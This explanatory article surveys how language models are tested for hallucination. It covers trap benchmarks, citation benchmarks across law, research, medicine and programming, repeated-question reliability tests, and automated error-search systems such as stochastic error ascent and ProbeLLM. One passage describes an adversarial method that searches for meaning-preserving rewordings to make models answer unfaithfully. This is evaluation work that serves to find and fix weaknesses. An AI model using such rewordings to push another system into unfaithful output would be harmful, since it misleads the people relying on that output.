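The TrapQA benchmark has two parts. One contains 500 everyday choices in which the tempting option breaks some practical constraint. DeepSeek's model chose wrongly in 36.4% of cases, Claude in 16.2%, GPT in 8.8% and Gemini in 3.6%. The other part has 2,925 questions about pairs of similar scientists. Each question gives a biography that would fit either scientist, then adds a fact that rules one of them out. In a simplified example, the model must say whether Albert Einstein or Enrico Fermi is the physicist who did *not*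 formulate special relativity. Some models pick Einstein because the phrase "special relativity" is so closely tied to his name. When choosing between the two names, eight configurations of GPT, Gemini, Claude and DeepSeek had error rates from 2.5% to 37.2%.

Hu and colleagues also asked the model about the decisive facts separately. In many of the failed cases it answered these questions correctly, so it had the knowledge but didn't use it. Giving such a model more facts about Fermi would probably not help.

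They also offer a mathematical account. Let *y*ₛ be the tempting answer to a prompt *z*, and *y*\* the right one. Each answer has a route leading to it, made up of a cue *k* (such as "50 meters") and a task *t* that the cue usually goes with (choosing how to travel). If π(*k*, *t*) is the frequency of that pair in the training text, then roughly

P(*y*ₛ | *z*) / P(*y*\* | *z*) ≳ [π(*k*ₛ, *t*ₛ) / π(*k*\*, *t*\*)] × [P(*y*ₛ | *z*; *k*ₛ, *t*ₛ) / P(*y*\* | *z*; *k*\*, *t*\*)].

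The first ratio compares how common the two routes are. The second compares how firmly each route leads to its answer, and Hu and colleagues assume this ratio is at least 1. If the tempting route is much more common in training, the model gives the tempting answer.

The derivation depends on the strong assumption that the prompt itself doesn't shift the balance between the two routes. This nearly assumes the behavior it is supposed to explain, that the model ignores the decisive detail. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that the assumption fails when a model has often seen the two cues together, and that the model may then answer correctly. The separate questions about facts are better evidence than the theorem. Whether these errors count as hallucinations depends on the definition, and Fan and colleagues would presumably call the car wash answer a reasoning error.

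### Citations on specialist subjects

HalluHard combines obscure subjects with a demand for sources, and continues the conversation for three turns. Fan and colleagues assembled 950 opening questions, which they call seeds, with 250 each in law, research and medicine, and 200 in programming.

Most of the legal seeds came from an earlier study of AI tools for legal research. A language model wrote another 50 based on California bar exams, and a law student checked them. For the research seeds, GPT-5-mini wrote questions from the abstracts of papers published up to 2023, early enough that the tested models could have been trained on them. Half of these papers had 5 to 30 citations, and the rest had more than 1,000. The medical seeds came from published guidelines, such as those of the British body NICE. The programming seeds covered Python, R, Scala and Elixir. One asks for five Scala libraries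 that implement a particular method of keeping servers synchronized, and a model that can name only three real ones may make up the rest.

Most of these questions are straightforward. One research seed asks how survival analysis, the statistics of the time until an event such as death, treats people for whom the event hasn't yet been observed. Any textbook covers this, but having to cite sources makes the question difficult. A model can explain survival analysis quite well in general terms and still fail to identify which paper established which point.

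After the first answer, a second language model plays the user, reading the conversation and writing a natural follow-up question, then another after the next answer. To limit costs, Fan and colleagues ran 100 seeds per subject in law, research and medicine, and sampled five claims from each answer. With three answers per conversation, this gives at most 1,500 claims per subject for each model. An automated judge then checked each claim and its citation on the web. In programming, where models seldom cite sources, it judged each of the 600 answers as a whole.

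| Model | Law | Research | Medicine | Programming (share of answers) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | 77.3% | 96.9% | 95.3% | 71.0% |
| GPT-5 | 52.8% | 91.1% | 92.8% | 50.3% |
| GPT-5.2 thinking | 33.5% | 75.3% | 74.0% | 32.2% |
| GPT-5.2 thinking, with search | 35.6% | 52.6% | 48.8% | 15.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 44.8% | 84.0% | 85.6% | 25.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.5, with search | 33.0% | 29.6% | 29.2% | 29.0% |
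| Gemini 3 Pro | 46.0% | 84.1% | 85.9% | 31.7% |
| DeepSeek Reasoner | 55.7% | 88.6% | 88.1% | 74.6% |

Fan and colleagues report that even the best configuration, Opus 4.5 with search, hallucinated in about 30% of cases, compared with about 60% for Opus 4.5 without search. Each figure averages four rates, three measured per claim and one per answer. Across the three subjects measured per claim, Opus 4.5 averaged 31% with search and 71% without. Without search, GPT-5.2 thinking had a lower overall average than Opus 4.5, at 53.8%. These figures date from February 2026, and developers have since replaced the leading models in the table, so the differences between conditions are more likely to last than the rates themselves.

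Search helped greatly in research and medicine, but it barely changed GPT-5.2's hallucination rate in law, and Opus 4.5 did slightly worse at programming with search than without. Without search, the models already did much better in law than in research or medicine, perhaps because bar exams test rules that thousands of web pages explain, whereas half of the research questions come from rarely cited papers.

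More capable models hallucinated less. In OpenAI's GPT-5 family, the average hallucination rate fell from 85.1% for the smallest model to 71.8% for the standard one and 58.8% for GPT-5.2. More reasoning had less consistent effects. On legal questions, GPT-5.2's rate was 46.4% with no reasoning, 28.8% with a little, 33.5% with a medium amount and 25.7% with a lot. Opus 4.5 stayed at about 45% at every setting, but the number of different sources it cited rose from 734 at low reasoning effort to 1,073 at high. At the same hallucination rate, an answer with more claims contains more false ones, so a reader may be worse off even though the score is unchanged.

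In law, research and medicine, hallucination rates rose as conversations went on. Fan and colleagues suggest that a model's earlier mistakes lead to later ones. The model receives the whole conversation, including its own answers, each time it responds. If its first answer attributes a method to a paper that doesn't exist, that citation becomes part of the next prompt, where it looks like an established fact. The model may then cite the paper again or add details.

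Exact repetition accounts for only part of the rise, since at most about a fifth of a model's incorrect first-turn references reappeared later. That count misses new errors that build on old ones, so it may understate the influence of earlier errors. The follow-up questions may also be harder. The second model is told to be specific, and a specific question about a research paper tends to need a rarer fact. In programming, where follow-ups narrowed the task to something like fixing one function, hallucination rates fell from turn to turn. A tester could separate the two explanations by asking the third question in a fresh conversation, as Husain and Shankar suggest for the shopping bot.

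### The same question in different words

Rewording a question without changing its meaning shouldn't change a model's answer, particularly when the model is given the relevant text. Sharma, Formento and Lomuscio (2026) tested this in *Eliciting Intrinsic Hallucinations in LLMs via Semantically Equivalent Adversarial Attacks*. They gave models a question and a passage to answer from, then kept the passage fixed while software searched for rewordings that made the answer less faithful to it. If a reworded question also retrieved different pages, as it might in a real system, the tester couldn't tell whether the search or the model had failed.

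They counted two questions, *q* and *q′*, as equivalent only if each entails the other:

Eq(*q*, *q′*) = Entail(*q* ⇒ *q′*) ∧ Entail(*q′* ⇒ *q*).

Checking in both directions is useful because a rewording can easily add or drop a condition. For example, "Which drugs did the trial test?" and "Which drugs did the trial find effective?" look similar but can have different correct answers. A language model did the checking, so some accepted pairs may still differ slightly in meaning.

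Sharma and colleagues tested five open and five closed models on three datasets. Rewording the questions substantially reduced faithfulness to the passage, by up to 50% for GPT-5-mini. They describe this as a worst case. The software searched for wordings that did damage, so the result doesn't mean that half of ordinary rewordings lead to unfaithful answers. Some of the search methods also made models more likely to reply that they couldn't answer. When the passage contains the answer, that reply fails to use the evidence, but many readers wouldn't call it a hallucination because nothing is made up. The results still show that supplying the right document doesn't guarantee a faithful answer, and that a test with only one wording of each question can miss this.

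### The same question again

The simplest variation is to repeat a question unchanged, which can expose guessing, as it did with Kalai's birthday. Two recent projects do this, one with easy puzzles and the other with public information.

*Humanity’s First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, November 2026) tests whether models are reliable on tasks that most people find easy. Most of its authors are at Google DeepMind. The benchmark has 136 families of four closely related prompts, 544 in total. One prompt shows a picture and asks, "How many coffee mugs in the forefront do not have steam rising from them?" The answer is four. Another asks for the color of the third letter of each word in a neon sign.

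The project began with social media posts in which users showed off elementary mistakes by new models. Kelly and colleagues sorted these by skill and wrote new questions for each skill. They kept a question only if it was easy to explain, solvable without expertise, and surprising for a leading model to get wrong. At least one of five models also had to fail it at least once in four attempts.

Benchmarks often report either the share of single attempts that succeed or the share of tasks that a model solves at least once in several attempts. The second measure is called pass@4 when there are four attempts. Kelly and colleagues compare it with pass⁴, which requires success in all four. If a model succeeds with probability *p* on each attempt, and the attempts are independent, then

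pass@4 = 1 − (1 − *p*)⁴ and pass⁴ = *p*⁴.

A model that is right 65% of the time would score 98.5% on the first measure and 18% on the second. The main results use versions of both measures that cover a whole family of prompts, so a model also has to handle small changes to the task.

They tested 18 models. The top five got 96% to 98% of single attempts right and solved every family by the looser measure, but averaged only 85.8% by the stricter one. The best score was 92.4%, which Rojas (2026) attributes to OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra in *An AI reliability test scored one chatbot at over 92 percent*. Twelve models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic reached at least 98.5% by the looser measure, but their scores by the stricter one went as low as 18.6%, so some models that could do nearly all of the tasks did not do them reliably.

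Not all of this is evidence about hallucination. Errors of visual perception made up 73% of the wrong answers, and miscounting mugs is a different problem from inventing a citation. More reasoning also helped much less with the visual tasks than with text. The method still applies to factual questions, where getting the right answer once is weaker evidence than it may seem.

Full Fact applied the same idea to things people might want to know. From mid-July 2026, its staff put 22 questions to chatbots every day for ten weeks. They scored the answers by hand for factual accuracy, openness about sources and uncertainty, timeliness, consistency, and civic responsibility, which includes balance on contested subjects. The chatbots answered many of the questions accurately. Their recurring faults included presenting outdated information as current and giving rules for one part of the UK as if they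 applied in all four nations.

TRT Haber's *Beş yapay zeka sohbet botu doğruluk testine tabi tutuldu*, a Turkish news report on the project, names the chatbots as Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, DeepSeek and Grok, and describes some of the errors. When asked when England last won a major football trophy, several answered 2025 on some days and 2022 on others. The correct answer was 2025, when the women's team won the European Championship. On September 15, DeepSeek named Keir Starmer as prime minister, although Andy Burnham had taken over in July. Some chatbots gave the weekly payment to asylum seekers as £8.86, although it had changed to £9.95 in June 2025.

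Gemini made a more unusual mistake when asked how many migrants had reached the UK in small boats in the first half of 2026. On August 4, it took the year's total through August 1 (14,526) and subtracted the 2,316 arrivals in July. The subtraction is correct, but the result, 12,210, includes the arrivals on August 1. The figure looks like an official statistic, but no official source had published it.

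Asking the same question every day shows that answers change, but not why. The chatbot may sample different words, retrieve a different page, or be running on a newly updated model. The facts can also change, which is why Full Fact had to keep its reference answers up to date. Consistent answers can still be wrong, as they would have been if a chatbot had said 2022 every day.

### What a hand-written probe can establish

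A single failure is enough to show that a model has a weakness. If a model can say who formulated special relativity but picks Einstein when asked which physicist did not formulate it, the model can fail to use what it knows, even if this rarely happens. A well-matched pair of questions can also narrow down the cause, as with the questions about obscure and invented artworks.

Passing such a test establishes much less than failing it. A model that fails on 6% of questions about invented papers still has about a 5% chance of answering 50 of them without an error. The test also covers only the weaknesses its writer thought of.

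People often object that such questions are unnatural, which would be decisive if the aim were to estimate how often models hallucinate in ordinary use. Hardly anyone asks a chatbot for the height of Mount Everbriar, and Kelly and colleagues selected their questions partly because models got them wrong.

The weaknesses that artificial questions target, errors on rare facts and a tendency to answer rather than abstain, also appear with realistic questions. The Open Data Institute, a British nonprofit, tested models with more than 22,000 prompts designed to resemble real questions about public services, such as how to apply for the benefit universal credit. According to Computer Weekly's *Large language models provide unreliable answers about public services*, many answers were correct, but quality varied, especially on specialized or less common queries. The models tried to answer every question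 and rarely responded that they didn't know. Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, for example, incorrectly answered that a parent needs a court order to add an ex-partner's name to a child's birth certificate.

Some of the odd questions also resemble ones that real users ask. People misremember titles, and they ask about papers that another chatbot made up. The objection applies more strongly to the rewording study, because software chose the most damaging wordings and a user would come across them only by chance. But a service with millions of users will receive many different wordings, which its developers can't control.

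## Automated search for a model's errors

Software can write thousands of questions from an encyclopedia, including some on subjects that no human tester would think of, but it can't ask about everything. Song, Ding and colleagues (2025) searched 28.8 million Wikipedia paragraphs for facts that models get wrong (*Discovering Knowledge Deficiencies of Language Models on Massive Knowledge Base*). Writing 20,000 questions and having GPT-4o answer them cost about $41. At that price, asking one model 25 questions about every paragraph would cost about $1.5 million, and the test would still cover only what Wikipedia contains.

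A search can also miss errors if it asks each question only once or a few times. In *Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery*, Broadwater and Broadwater (2026) put 5,694 prompts to the small model Qwen 2.5 7B five times each, and 771 produced at least one unsafe reply. With 150 attempts each, 1,554 did. The overall share of unsafe replies was 7.5% both times, so five attempts per prompt gave a good estimate of the rate but missed about half of the prompts that failed at least once in 150 attempts. The study measured unsafe replies, not hallucinations, but a few attempts can miss rare hallucinations in the same way.

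Testers therefore fix a budget and choose what to ask next based on the answers so far. Stochastic error ascent, the method of Song and colleagues, looks for paragraphs similar to those the model has already got wrong. A newer system, ProbeLLM, builds a tree of questions and uses more of its budget on the branches that produce errors.

### Stochastic error ascent

Song and colleagues treat the search as an optimization problem. They want the set of paragraphs *S* on which the target model makes the most errors per question:

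maximize *T*(*S*) = (wrong answers to questions about *S*) / (all questions about *S*), with the total cost below *C*.

Solving this exactly would require testing every paragraph, so the algorithm improves *S* step by step. It relies on the assumption that errors cluster. If a model doesn't know where one photographer exhibited, it probably doesn't know where similar photographers did. The steps are as follows.

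1. Draw 40 paragraphs at random, spread over 13 broad Wikipedia categories.
2. Have GPT-4o write multiple-choice questions and answers from each paragraph and reword them, to make 25 questions per paragraph.
3. Put the questions to the target model. If it gets more than half of a paragraph's questions wrong, list the paragraph as a "source error" and take it out of the collection, so that the search can't go round in circles.
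4. Retrieve the 50 paragraphs most similar to each source error, and draw the next batch of 40 at random from these.
5. Drop any source error that has led mostly to paragraphs the model handles well.
6. Return to step 2 until the budget runs out.

To measure similarity, the software turns each text into an embedding, a list of numbers computed so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. Because comparing each source error with every paragraph would be slow, the software first finds the articles with the most similar summaries, then compares only the paragraphs in those articles.

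For step 5, the software records which source errors led to which later ones. It scores each source error *p* by the average error rate of its descendants *D*(*p*), meaning everything the search reached through it:

π(*p*) = (1 / |*D*(*p*)|) × Σ *T*(*v*), summed over every *v* in *D*(*p*).

It drops *p* if the score is below 50%. As published, this rule would remove nothing, because only paragraphs with more than 50% errors enter the record and an average over them can never fall below 50%. Yet the search found fewer errors when Song and colleagues switched pruning off, so their program presumably also counts retrieved paragraphs on which the model did well.

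They ran the search on eight models, including GPT-4o, o1-mini and DeepSeek-R1. Twenty rounds covered 800 paragraphs, about one in 36,000. They compared the search with AutoBencher, an earlier system that starts from a topic and repeatedly retrieves related pages to build a difficult benchmark. With the same number of questions, the average error rate was 0.38 for stochastic error ascent and 0.30 for AutoBencher. Each error cost $0.006 to find, a ninth of AutoBencher's $0.054. The advantage varied a good deal between models. Stochastic error ascent had an error rate of 0.42 on DeepSeek-V3, compared with 0.26 for AutoBencher, but on DeepSeek-R1 the rates were 0.30 and 0.27.

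Song and colleagues also compare their method with Automated Capability Discovery, in which a model invents tasks from its own knowledge, without an encyclopedia. They report finding 40.7 times as many errors at 1/599 of the cost per error. This advantage is much larger than in the first comparison but less meaningful, because they counted failed tasks for Automated Capability Discovery and failed paragraphs for their own method, and there is no reason to think the two are equivalent.

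The best evidence for the method is an experiment in which Song and colleagues replaced the similar paragraphs with random ones and changed nothing else. The overall error rate then barely rose from round to round, whereas with similar paragraphs it climbed steeply in the early rounds and then leveled off. GPT-4o wrote the questions the same way both times, so the choice of paragraphs must account for the difference.

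The search often finds errors that other models also make. Song and colleagues gave the questions selected for DeepSeek-V3 to six other models. DeepSeek-V3 scored 49%, and three of the six scored lower. Many of the questions were probably just about obscure facts. The missed questions include ones about the year James B. Stump received his doctorate and the venue of an exhibition in Dresden, which few web pages mention. A developer who wants to find errors specific to one model should also run the selected questions on others, and look first at those that only this model misses.

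### ProbeLLM's tree of questions

*ProbeLLM* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) generates new questions from those in five existing benchmarks. It uses Monte Carlo tree search, which game-playing programs use to decide which moves to examine more deeply. Each node of the tree is a question, stored with its reference answer, the tested model's answer and the verdict on that answer. A node's children are new questions that another model, the generator, writes from it. The generator can search the web and run Python code to work out or check the reference answer.

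The search has two regimes, Macro and Micro, each with its own tree. In Macro, the broad regime, the software groups the questions asked so far by subject, picks a typical one from each group, and prompts the generator to write about something different from all of them. In Micro, the local regime, the generator keeps the subject and changes a detail such as a name or a quantity. If the target has just given the wrong year for a physicist's doctorate, the next question might be about another physicist's doctorate in Micro, or about the rules of cricket in Macro.

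At every step the software has to choose a regime and then a node to extend. For each node *v* it keeps two counts: *N*(*v*), the number of questions it has generated by way of that node, and *E*(*v*), the number of those that the target got wrong. The estimated chance that the next question from this node will expose an error is *E*(*v*)/*N*(*v*). Always picking the highest estimate would be a mistake, because a node with one unlucky result might never get another try. The software therefore adds a bonus for nodes it has seldom used. Among the children of a node *u*, it picks the one with the highest upper confidence bound (UCB):

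UCB(*v*) = *E*(*v*)/*N*(*v*) + β √(ln *N*(*u*) / *N*(*v*)).

The constant β sets the weight of the bonus. Suppose the parent has 12 visits, node A has produced 6 failures in 10 questions, and node B has produced 1 failure in 2.

| | Failure rate | Bonus before β | Score with β = 1 | Score with β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Node A | 0.60 | 0.50 | 1.10 | 0.65 |
| Node B | 0.50 | 1.11 | 1.61 | 0.61 |

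With β = 1 the software picks B, because two questions are too few to judge it by. With β = 0.1 it picks A, which has the better record. The choice changes at a β of about 0.16. Either choice can also change as the target answers more questions. For example, if β is 1 and the target answers the next two questions from B correctly, B's score falls to 1.06 while A's rises slightly to 1.11, and the software switches to A.

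After the software picks a node, the generator writes a question from it, the target answers, and GPT-5.2 compares the answer with the reference. The software then updates the counts for every node on the path back to the root.

This rule doesn't quite match what Huang, Jiang and colleagues want from the search. Their stated aim is to find many error modes, with enough examples of each. As one way to score this, they suggest adding up the failures in each mode but counting no more than a fixed number *m* per mode:

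*U* = Σ min(*n*ₖ, *m*), where *n*ₖ is the number of failures in mode *k*.

If *m* is 10, fifty failures of one kind score 10, while ten failures of each of five kinds score 50. But the software doesn't sort failures into modes until the search is over, so the UCB rule can only use how often the target fails. The fiftieth misdated doctorate counts as much as the first. Only the broad regime and a limit on the number of children per node push the search toward variety.

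### Grouping the failures

Grouping failures by the wording of the questions mostly groups them by subject, but errors on one subject can have different causes, as in the example of the library's opening hours. ProbeLLM therefore has a language model describe how each wrong answer differs from the reference answer, appends this description to the question, and computes an embedding of the combined text.

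An algorithm called HDBSCAN then groups embeddings that lie in the same dense region and leaves isolated ones out as "noise". Researchers don't have to specify the number of groups in advance, which is useful when the aim is to find out how many error modes there are.

A language model describes each group of failures from about three examples at the group's center and several at its edge. Each edge failure comes with the most similar question that the target model answered correctly. Suppose the central failures are wrong dates for the doctorates of little-known physicists, and the nearest successes are correct dates for Nobel laureates. From the failures alone, the describing model might write only "gets dates wrong", but the successes give it reason to add "for people with little coverage", so a developer can better see where the weakness stops.

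Five annotators checked the results. When shown four failures from one group and one from another, they identified the odd one out 93% of the time. They also rated the descriptions between 4.3 and 4.5 out of 5 for faithfulness to the examples, specificity and usefulness. The failures within each group evidently have something in common, but it may only be their subject. For example, one group found for GPT-5.2 concerns hyperfine splitting in a type of spectroscopy, which doesn't explain how the model goes wrong.

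A convincing description of an error can also give the wrong cause. *ProbeAgent* (November 2026) tests such explanations for AI agents, systems that carry out tasks in several steps. Its software writes new tasks that change the setting but keep the condition thought to cause the error, then runs the same agent to see whether the error recurs. For instance, if an agent seems to fail because a file has an unusual date format, it should fail again with a different file in the same format. This test gives stronger evidence than an annotator's rating because it can show that the explanation is wrong. *ProEval* (2026) combines error search with estimating overall performance, and *EvalRx* (2026) combines it with making and verifying repairs.

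### Error rates and counts of error modes

Huang, Jiang and colleagues ran ProbeLLM on 12 target models, with 100 generated questions for each of the five starting benchmarks. Error rates on individual benchmarks ranged from 31% to 90%. For four of the models, the researchers also grouped the failures from the existing benchmarks for comparison.

| Target model | Average error rate with ProbeLLM | Groups from existing benchmarks | Groups from ProbeLLM |
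|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 42% | 4 | 10 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 59% | 2 | 11 |
| Ministral 14B | 65% | 6 | 18 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 80% | 4 | 19 |

ProbeLLM's groups were also smaller, averaging 11 to 14 failures, compared with 25 to 114 for the existing benchmarks. When Huang, Jiang and colleagues pooled equal numbers of failures from both sources and grouped them, few groups contained failures from both, so ProbeLLM was finding errors that the benchmarks had missed.

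The number of additional kinds of error the search found is less certain, because some of the extra groups may be a side effect of how the generator writes questions. In the local regime, it writes close variants of questions that the target got wrong. The embeddings of these variants are close together, and HDBSCAN identifies dense groups of embeddings as clusters. A fixed benchmark has few near-duplicates.

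The groups also depend on the HDBSCAN settings. Huang, Jiang and colleagues tried a range of settings and looked at pairs of failures that were grouped together under at least one of them. On average, such a pair was grouped together under 55% to 82% of the settings, depending on the target. They call this highly consistent, but for the target with the lowest figure, pairs were apart almost as often as together.

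Many failures end up in no group. Across five target models, the share classed as noise ranged from 31.7% for Grok 4.1 Fast to 50.5% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Repairing all 11 of Claude's error modes would still leave about half of its failures.

AutoDetect is an earlier system in which one model infers weak topics from the target's low-scoring answers and another writes harder questions on them. With Llama 3.1 8B as the target, 60.9% of the failures AutoDetect found were noise, compared with 37.0% of those ProbeLLM found. AutoDetect's error rates were also lower, at 38% to 67% compared with 71% to 90% for ProbeLLM. Part of that gap may be because Huang, Jiang and colleagues ran AutoDetect for at most three rounds at a time.

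With GPT-5.2 as the generator, a test case cost less than $0.10 on average, so a run of 500 questions costs under $50, which is cheap enough to repeat for every new version of a model.

Many of the tested models were already old when the paper appeared, including Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o mini and Llama 3.1, which all date from 2024. In a separate comparison of OpenAI models, the error rate fell from 75% for GPT-3.5 Turbo to 29% for GPT-5.2, released in December 2025, and the number of groups of failures fell from 16 to 5. The error rate for Mistral's models also fell, from 81% to 57%, but the oldest and newest models both had 16 groups. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote the questions, GPT-5.2 had 10 groups instead of 5. Because the count depends on the search method as well as the model, it is useful mainly for comparing versions of a model under the same method.

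### Which failures are the target's hallucinations?

Many of these errors aren't hallucinations under any of the definitions in the first section. ProbeLLM starts from five benchmarks, including MBPP, a set of short programming tasks, where a wrong result is a bug in the code, and HellaSwag, where the task is to choose the most plausible continuation of an everyday scene.

Stochastic error ascent comes closer, since all of its questions concern facts. But they are multiple-choice, so a model that might have said "I don't know" has to pick an option. To check whether such errors carry over to open questions, Song and colleagues rewrote five that GPT-4o had missed, and it answered all five falsely. Asked about an event that included a series by the photographer Mimi Cherono Ng'ok, it named the 2019 Whitney Biennial in New York and added several sentences on what the show had done for her career.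 The right answer was African Photography Encounters. This is clearly a hallucination, but five questions are too few to show what share of the multiple-choice errors would become hallucinations on open questions. A tester interested in hallucinations should put the selected questions in open form and let the model abstain.

Some recorded failures may not be the target's errors. If the generator writes a wrong reference answer and the target gives the right one, the software records a failure. ProbeLLM's annotators judged the reference answer correct in 93.6% of cases, which leaves 6.4% wrong or doubtful. This hardly matters for a target that fails on 80% of questions, but for GPT-5.2, which fails on 29%, faulty references could account for more than a fifth of the failures. The annotators agreed with every verdict they checked from the automated judge, but the judge only compares the answer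 with the reference, so their agreement doesn't rule out faulty references.

Results with other generators give further reason for suspicion. Huang, Jiang and colleagues repeated the search with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and the older Llama 3.3 70B. All four targets had higher error rates when Llama wrote the questions. GPT-5.2's rate rose from 32% to 46%, and Gemini 2.5 Flash's from 31% to 56%. It seems more likely that a weaker generator writes more faulty questions, though Llama may have written harder ones. Checking the reference answers separately for each generator would show which explanation is right.

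The search can make this problem worse because the UCB rule favors nodes that produce recorded failures, whatever their cause. If the generator makes errors on a chemistry topic, its questions there will produce many false failures, and the search will generate more such questions. People should therefore check a sample of the references from the branches with the most recorded failures, where faulty references are most likely to collect.

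Song and colleagues had five students check 1,000 of their questions, and all 1,000 passed. The students compared each answer with the Wikipedia paragraph it came from, so the check would not catch an error in the paragraph itself or a second defensible option.

Another result from Song and colleagues is hard to reconcile with the questions being so clean. They gave GPT-4o 1,000 questions it had missed, this time with the relevant facts from Wikipedia in the prompt, and it got only 28.6% right. They conclude that the model relies on its memory over the text in the prompt. That may be part of the explanation, but GPT-4o had written these questions and answers from the same paragraphs. If the questions have four options, as in the published example, random guessing would get 25%. A result so close to chance suggests that something may be wrong with the questions or the prompting, and someone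 should read a few dozen of the failures before building on the finding.

### Errors the search has not reached

A similarity-based search finds more errors like those it has already found. When Song and colleagues started from paragraphs spread over 13 categories, the errors of GPT-4o and two other models were mainly in culture and the arts. With completely random starting paragraphs, the main error topics across the models included baseball, soccer, railway projects and Russian districts. They acknowledge that the starting set affects the result. To widen the search, they trained a small model to predict from a paragraph's text whether GPT-4o would fail on it, but it was right only 66% to 68% of the time.

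Broadwater and Broadwater took the prompts on which Qwen had not failed in five attempts and ranked them by similarity to prompts on which it had failed. The top tenth contained 2.4 times as many hidden failures as a random tenth would, and a trained predictor raised this to 2.5 times. Testing the top-ranked prompts first therefore saves effort, but even with the predictor, about three-quarters of the hidden failures were outside the top tenth.

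To decide whether to continue, a tester would like to know how much is left to find. Statistics offers an estimate for this, which Alan Turing and his assistant I. J. Good devised while breaking the German navy's Enigma cipher in the Second World War, according to The Fuzzing Book's *When To Stop Fuzzing*. If *n* is the number of failures in a random sample and *n*₁ is the number of error modes that occur exactly once in it, then

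P(the next failure belongs to a new mode) ≈ *n*₁ / *n*.

If a tester draws 200 failures at random, sorts them into modes, and finds 30 modes with only one failure each, then about 30/200, or 15%, of further failures should belong to modes not yet seen. If one of the 200 failures is set aside at random, its mode will be missing from the other 199 only if that mode occurred once, which is true of 30 of the 200. One more failure from the same source should belong to a new mode about as often. The prediction by Kalai and colleagues about birthdays that appear only once in the training text rests on the same reasoning.

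The Good–Turing estimate gives the share of future failures that will come from undiscovered modes, but not the number of those modes. Ecologists counting species face the same problem, and they estimate a minimum from the numbers of species seen exactly once and exactly twice. If *n*₁ failure modes have occurred exactly once and *n*₂ exactly twice, at least about *n*₁²/(2*n*₂) modes remain undiscovered. With 30 modes seen once and 15 seen twice, that is at least about 30 more modes, all presumably rare.

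A sample of 200 gives only a rough figure. Kalai and colleagues quote a guarantee that, with a probability of at least 1 − γ, the estimate is off by no more than

1/*n* + 2.42 √(ln(4/γ) / *n*).

For 200 failures and 95% confidence, the error bound is 36 percentage points, so if the estimate is 15%, the true share could be anywhere from 0% to 51%. Guaranteeing an error of at most 5 points would take more than 10,000 failures. The formula covers the worst case, and the estimate is usually much closer, but a tester still shouldn't treat 15% as meaningfully different from 12%.

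The estimate also depends on what counts as one mode. *Blind-Spot Mass* (2026), which applies the same idea to machine-learning systems in use, treats this choice as a key step. If a tester splits "wrong details about exhibitions" into wrong venues, wrong years and wrong artists, more modes will occur only once, and the estimate will rise even though the failures haven't changed. ProbeLLM groups failures with HDBSCAN, which never forms a group of one, so an estimate from its groups alone would always be zero. If each failure that HDBSCAN labels as noise were counted as a separate mode, the estimate for Claude 3.5 Sonnet would be about 50%.

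A more basic difficulty is that the estimate assumes independent draws from a source that doesn't change. An automated search deliberately breaks this assumption. After finding a new failure mode, it tries similar questions and finds the same mode again, which leaves few modes with a count of one. If a search finds 10 modes and collects 20 failures of each, no mode has a count of one, so the estimate implies that nothing is left to discover, even though the search may never have included a question about medicine.

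Software testers have met this problem in fuzzing, which means feeding a program huge numbers of generated inputs to make it crash. Böhme (2018), in *STADS*, applied the Good–Turing estimate to a fuzzer that adapts to its own results and found that the estimate worked reasonably well on six programs. But Böhme, Liyanage and Wüstholz (2021), in *Estimating Residual Risk in Greybox Fuzzing*, found that the standard estimates substantially understate the remaining risk for adaptive fuzzers. An engineer who relies on these estimates may need to run the test orders of magnitude longer to reach the intended level of safety. They propose estimators that correct for the bias.

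Those corrections can't be applied directly to language models, where the "species" are categories that a person or another model has made up. It is simpler to set aside part of the budget for random questions and apply the Good–Turing estimate only to the failures among those. This is slow for a good model. If it fails on one random question in ten, collecting 200 failures takes about 2,000 questions. The result also holds only for the pool the questions came from. A random sample of questions about Wikipedia can show how much the search has missed there, but it gives no information about errors in summarizing a user's contract.

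## Deciding whether an answer is hallucinated

An automated search produces answers much faster than people can check them, so software checks most of the answers behind published hallucination rates. The reliability of these checks depends on what the software compares each answer with and how often it gets the comparison wrong.

### Comparing an answer with a reference

When a question has one short answer, such as a year or a name, the tester can check the target's reply against a stored answer. An exact text comparison would mark "the fifth of May" wrong against "May 5", so testers often ask a language model whether the two mean the same thing. SimpleQA sorts replies into correct, incorrect and not attempted, which separates abstentions from errors.

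A weak judge can fail even at this kind of matching. In *MonperrusBench*, Monperrus (2026) asked 29 models for a biography of himself and marked the false statements from his own knowledge. He then gave five judge models the biographies and a list of the falsehoods he had found, and asked which falsehoods appeared in each biography. Gemini 3 Pro found 87.5% of them, and 98.7% of its reports were right. GPT-4o mini found 34%, and only a quarter of its reports were right. Neither could have caught a falsehood that was missing from the list. The test covers only one person and one question, but it shows that the choice of judge can matter even when the judge has a reference.

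The reference answer may also be wrong. If 3% of a benchmark's reference answers are faulty, as SimpleQA estimates for its own, a model that is wrong on 2% of questions will appear wrong on about 5%. A faulty reference can also hide an error, since a model that learned the same mistake from the same web page is marked correct. Rechecking the questions that several strong models miss will find some faulty references, but not those that the models agree with.

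### Checking a summary against its source

A summary has no single right wording, so the judge has to compare it with the whole document. The software company Vectara does this for its public hallucination leaderboard. Each model summarizes more than 7,700 articles, some as long as 32,000 tokens, and is told to use only the given passage and infer nothing. Vectara's detection model, HHEM, scores each summary between 0 and 1, and Vectara counts any summary that scores below 0.5 as a hallucination. Refusals don't count, but the leaderboard shows how often each model answered.

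This method needs few resources and treats every model the same way. However, a summary with one wrong date and one that is mostly invented each count as one hallucination, and the score doesn't show which sentence is wrong. Vectara also sells HHEM, and its description of the leaderboard doesn't give HHEM's error rate, so readers can't tell how many of the flagged summaries contain a hallucination.

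### Splitting a long answer into claims

A long answer usually mixes true and false statements. FActScore, a method from 2023, therefore breaks the answer into atomic claims, each stating a single fact, and checks them one by one against outside evidence. "Marie Curie, who was born in Warsaw, won the 1903 Nobel Prize in Physics with her husband" becomes three claims: "Marie Curie was born in Warsaw", "Marie Curie won the 1903 Nobel Prize in Physics", and "Marie Curie shared the 1903 Nobel Prize in Physics with her husband". Each claim has to make sense on its own, so the software must use "Marie Curie" rather than "she".

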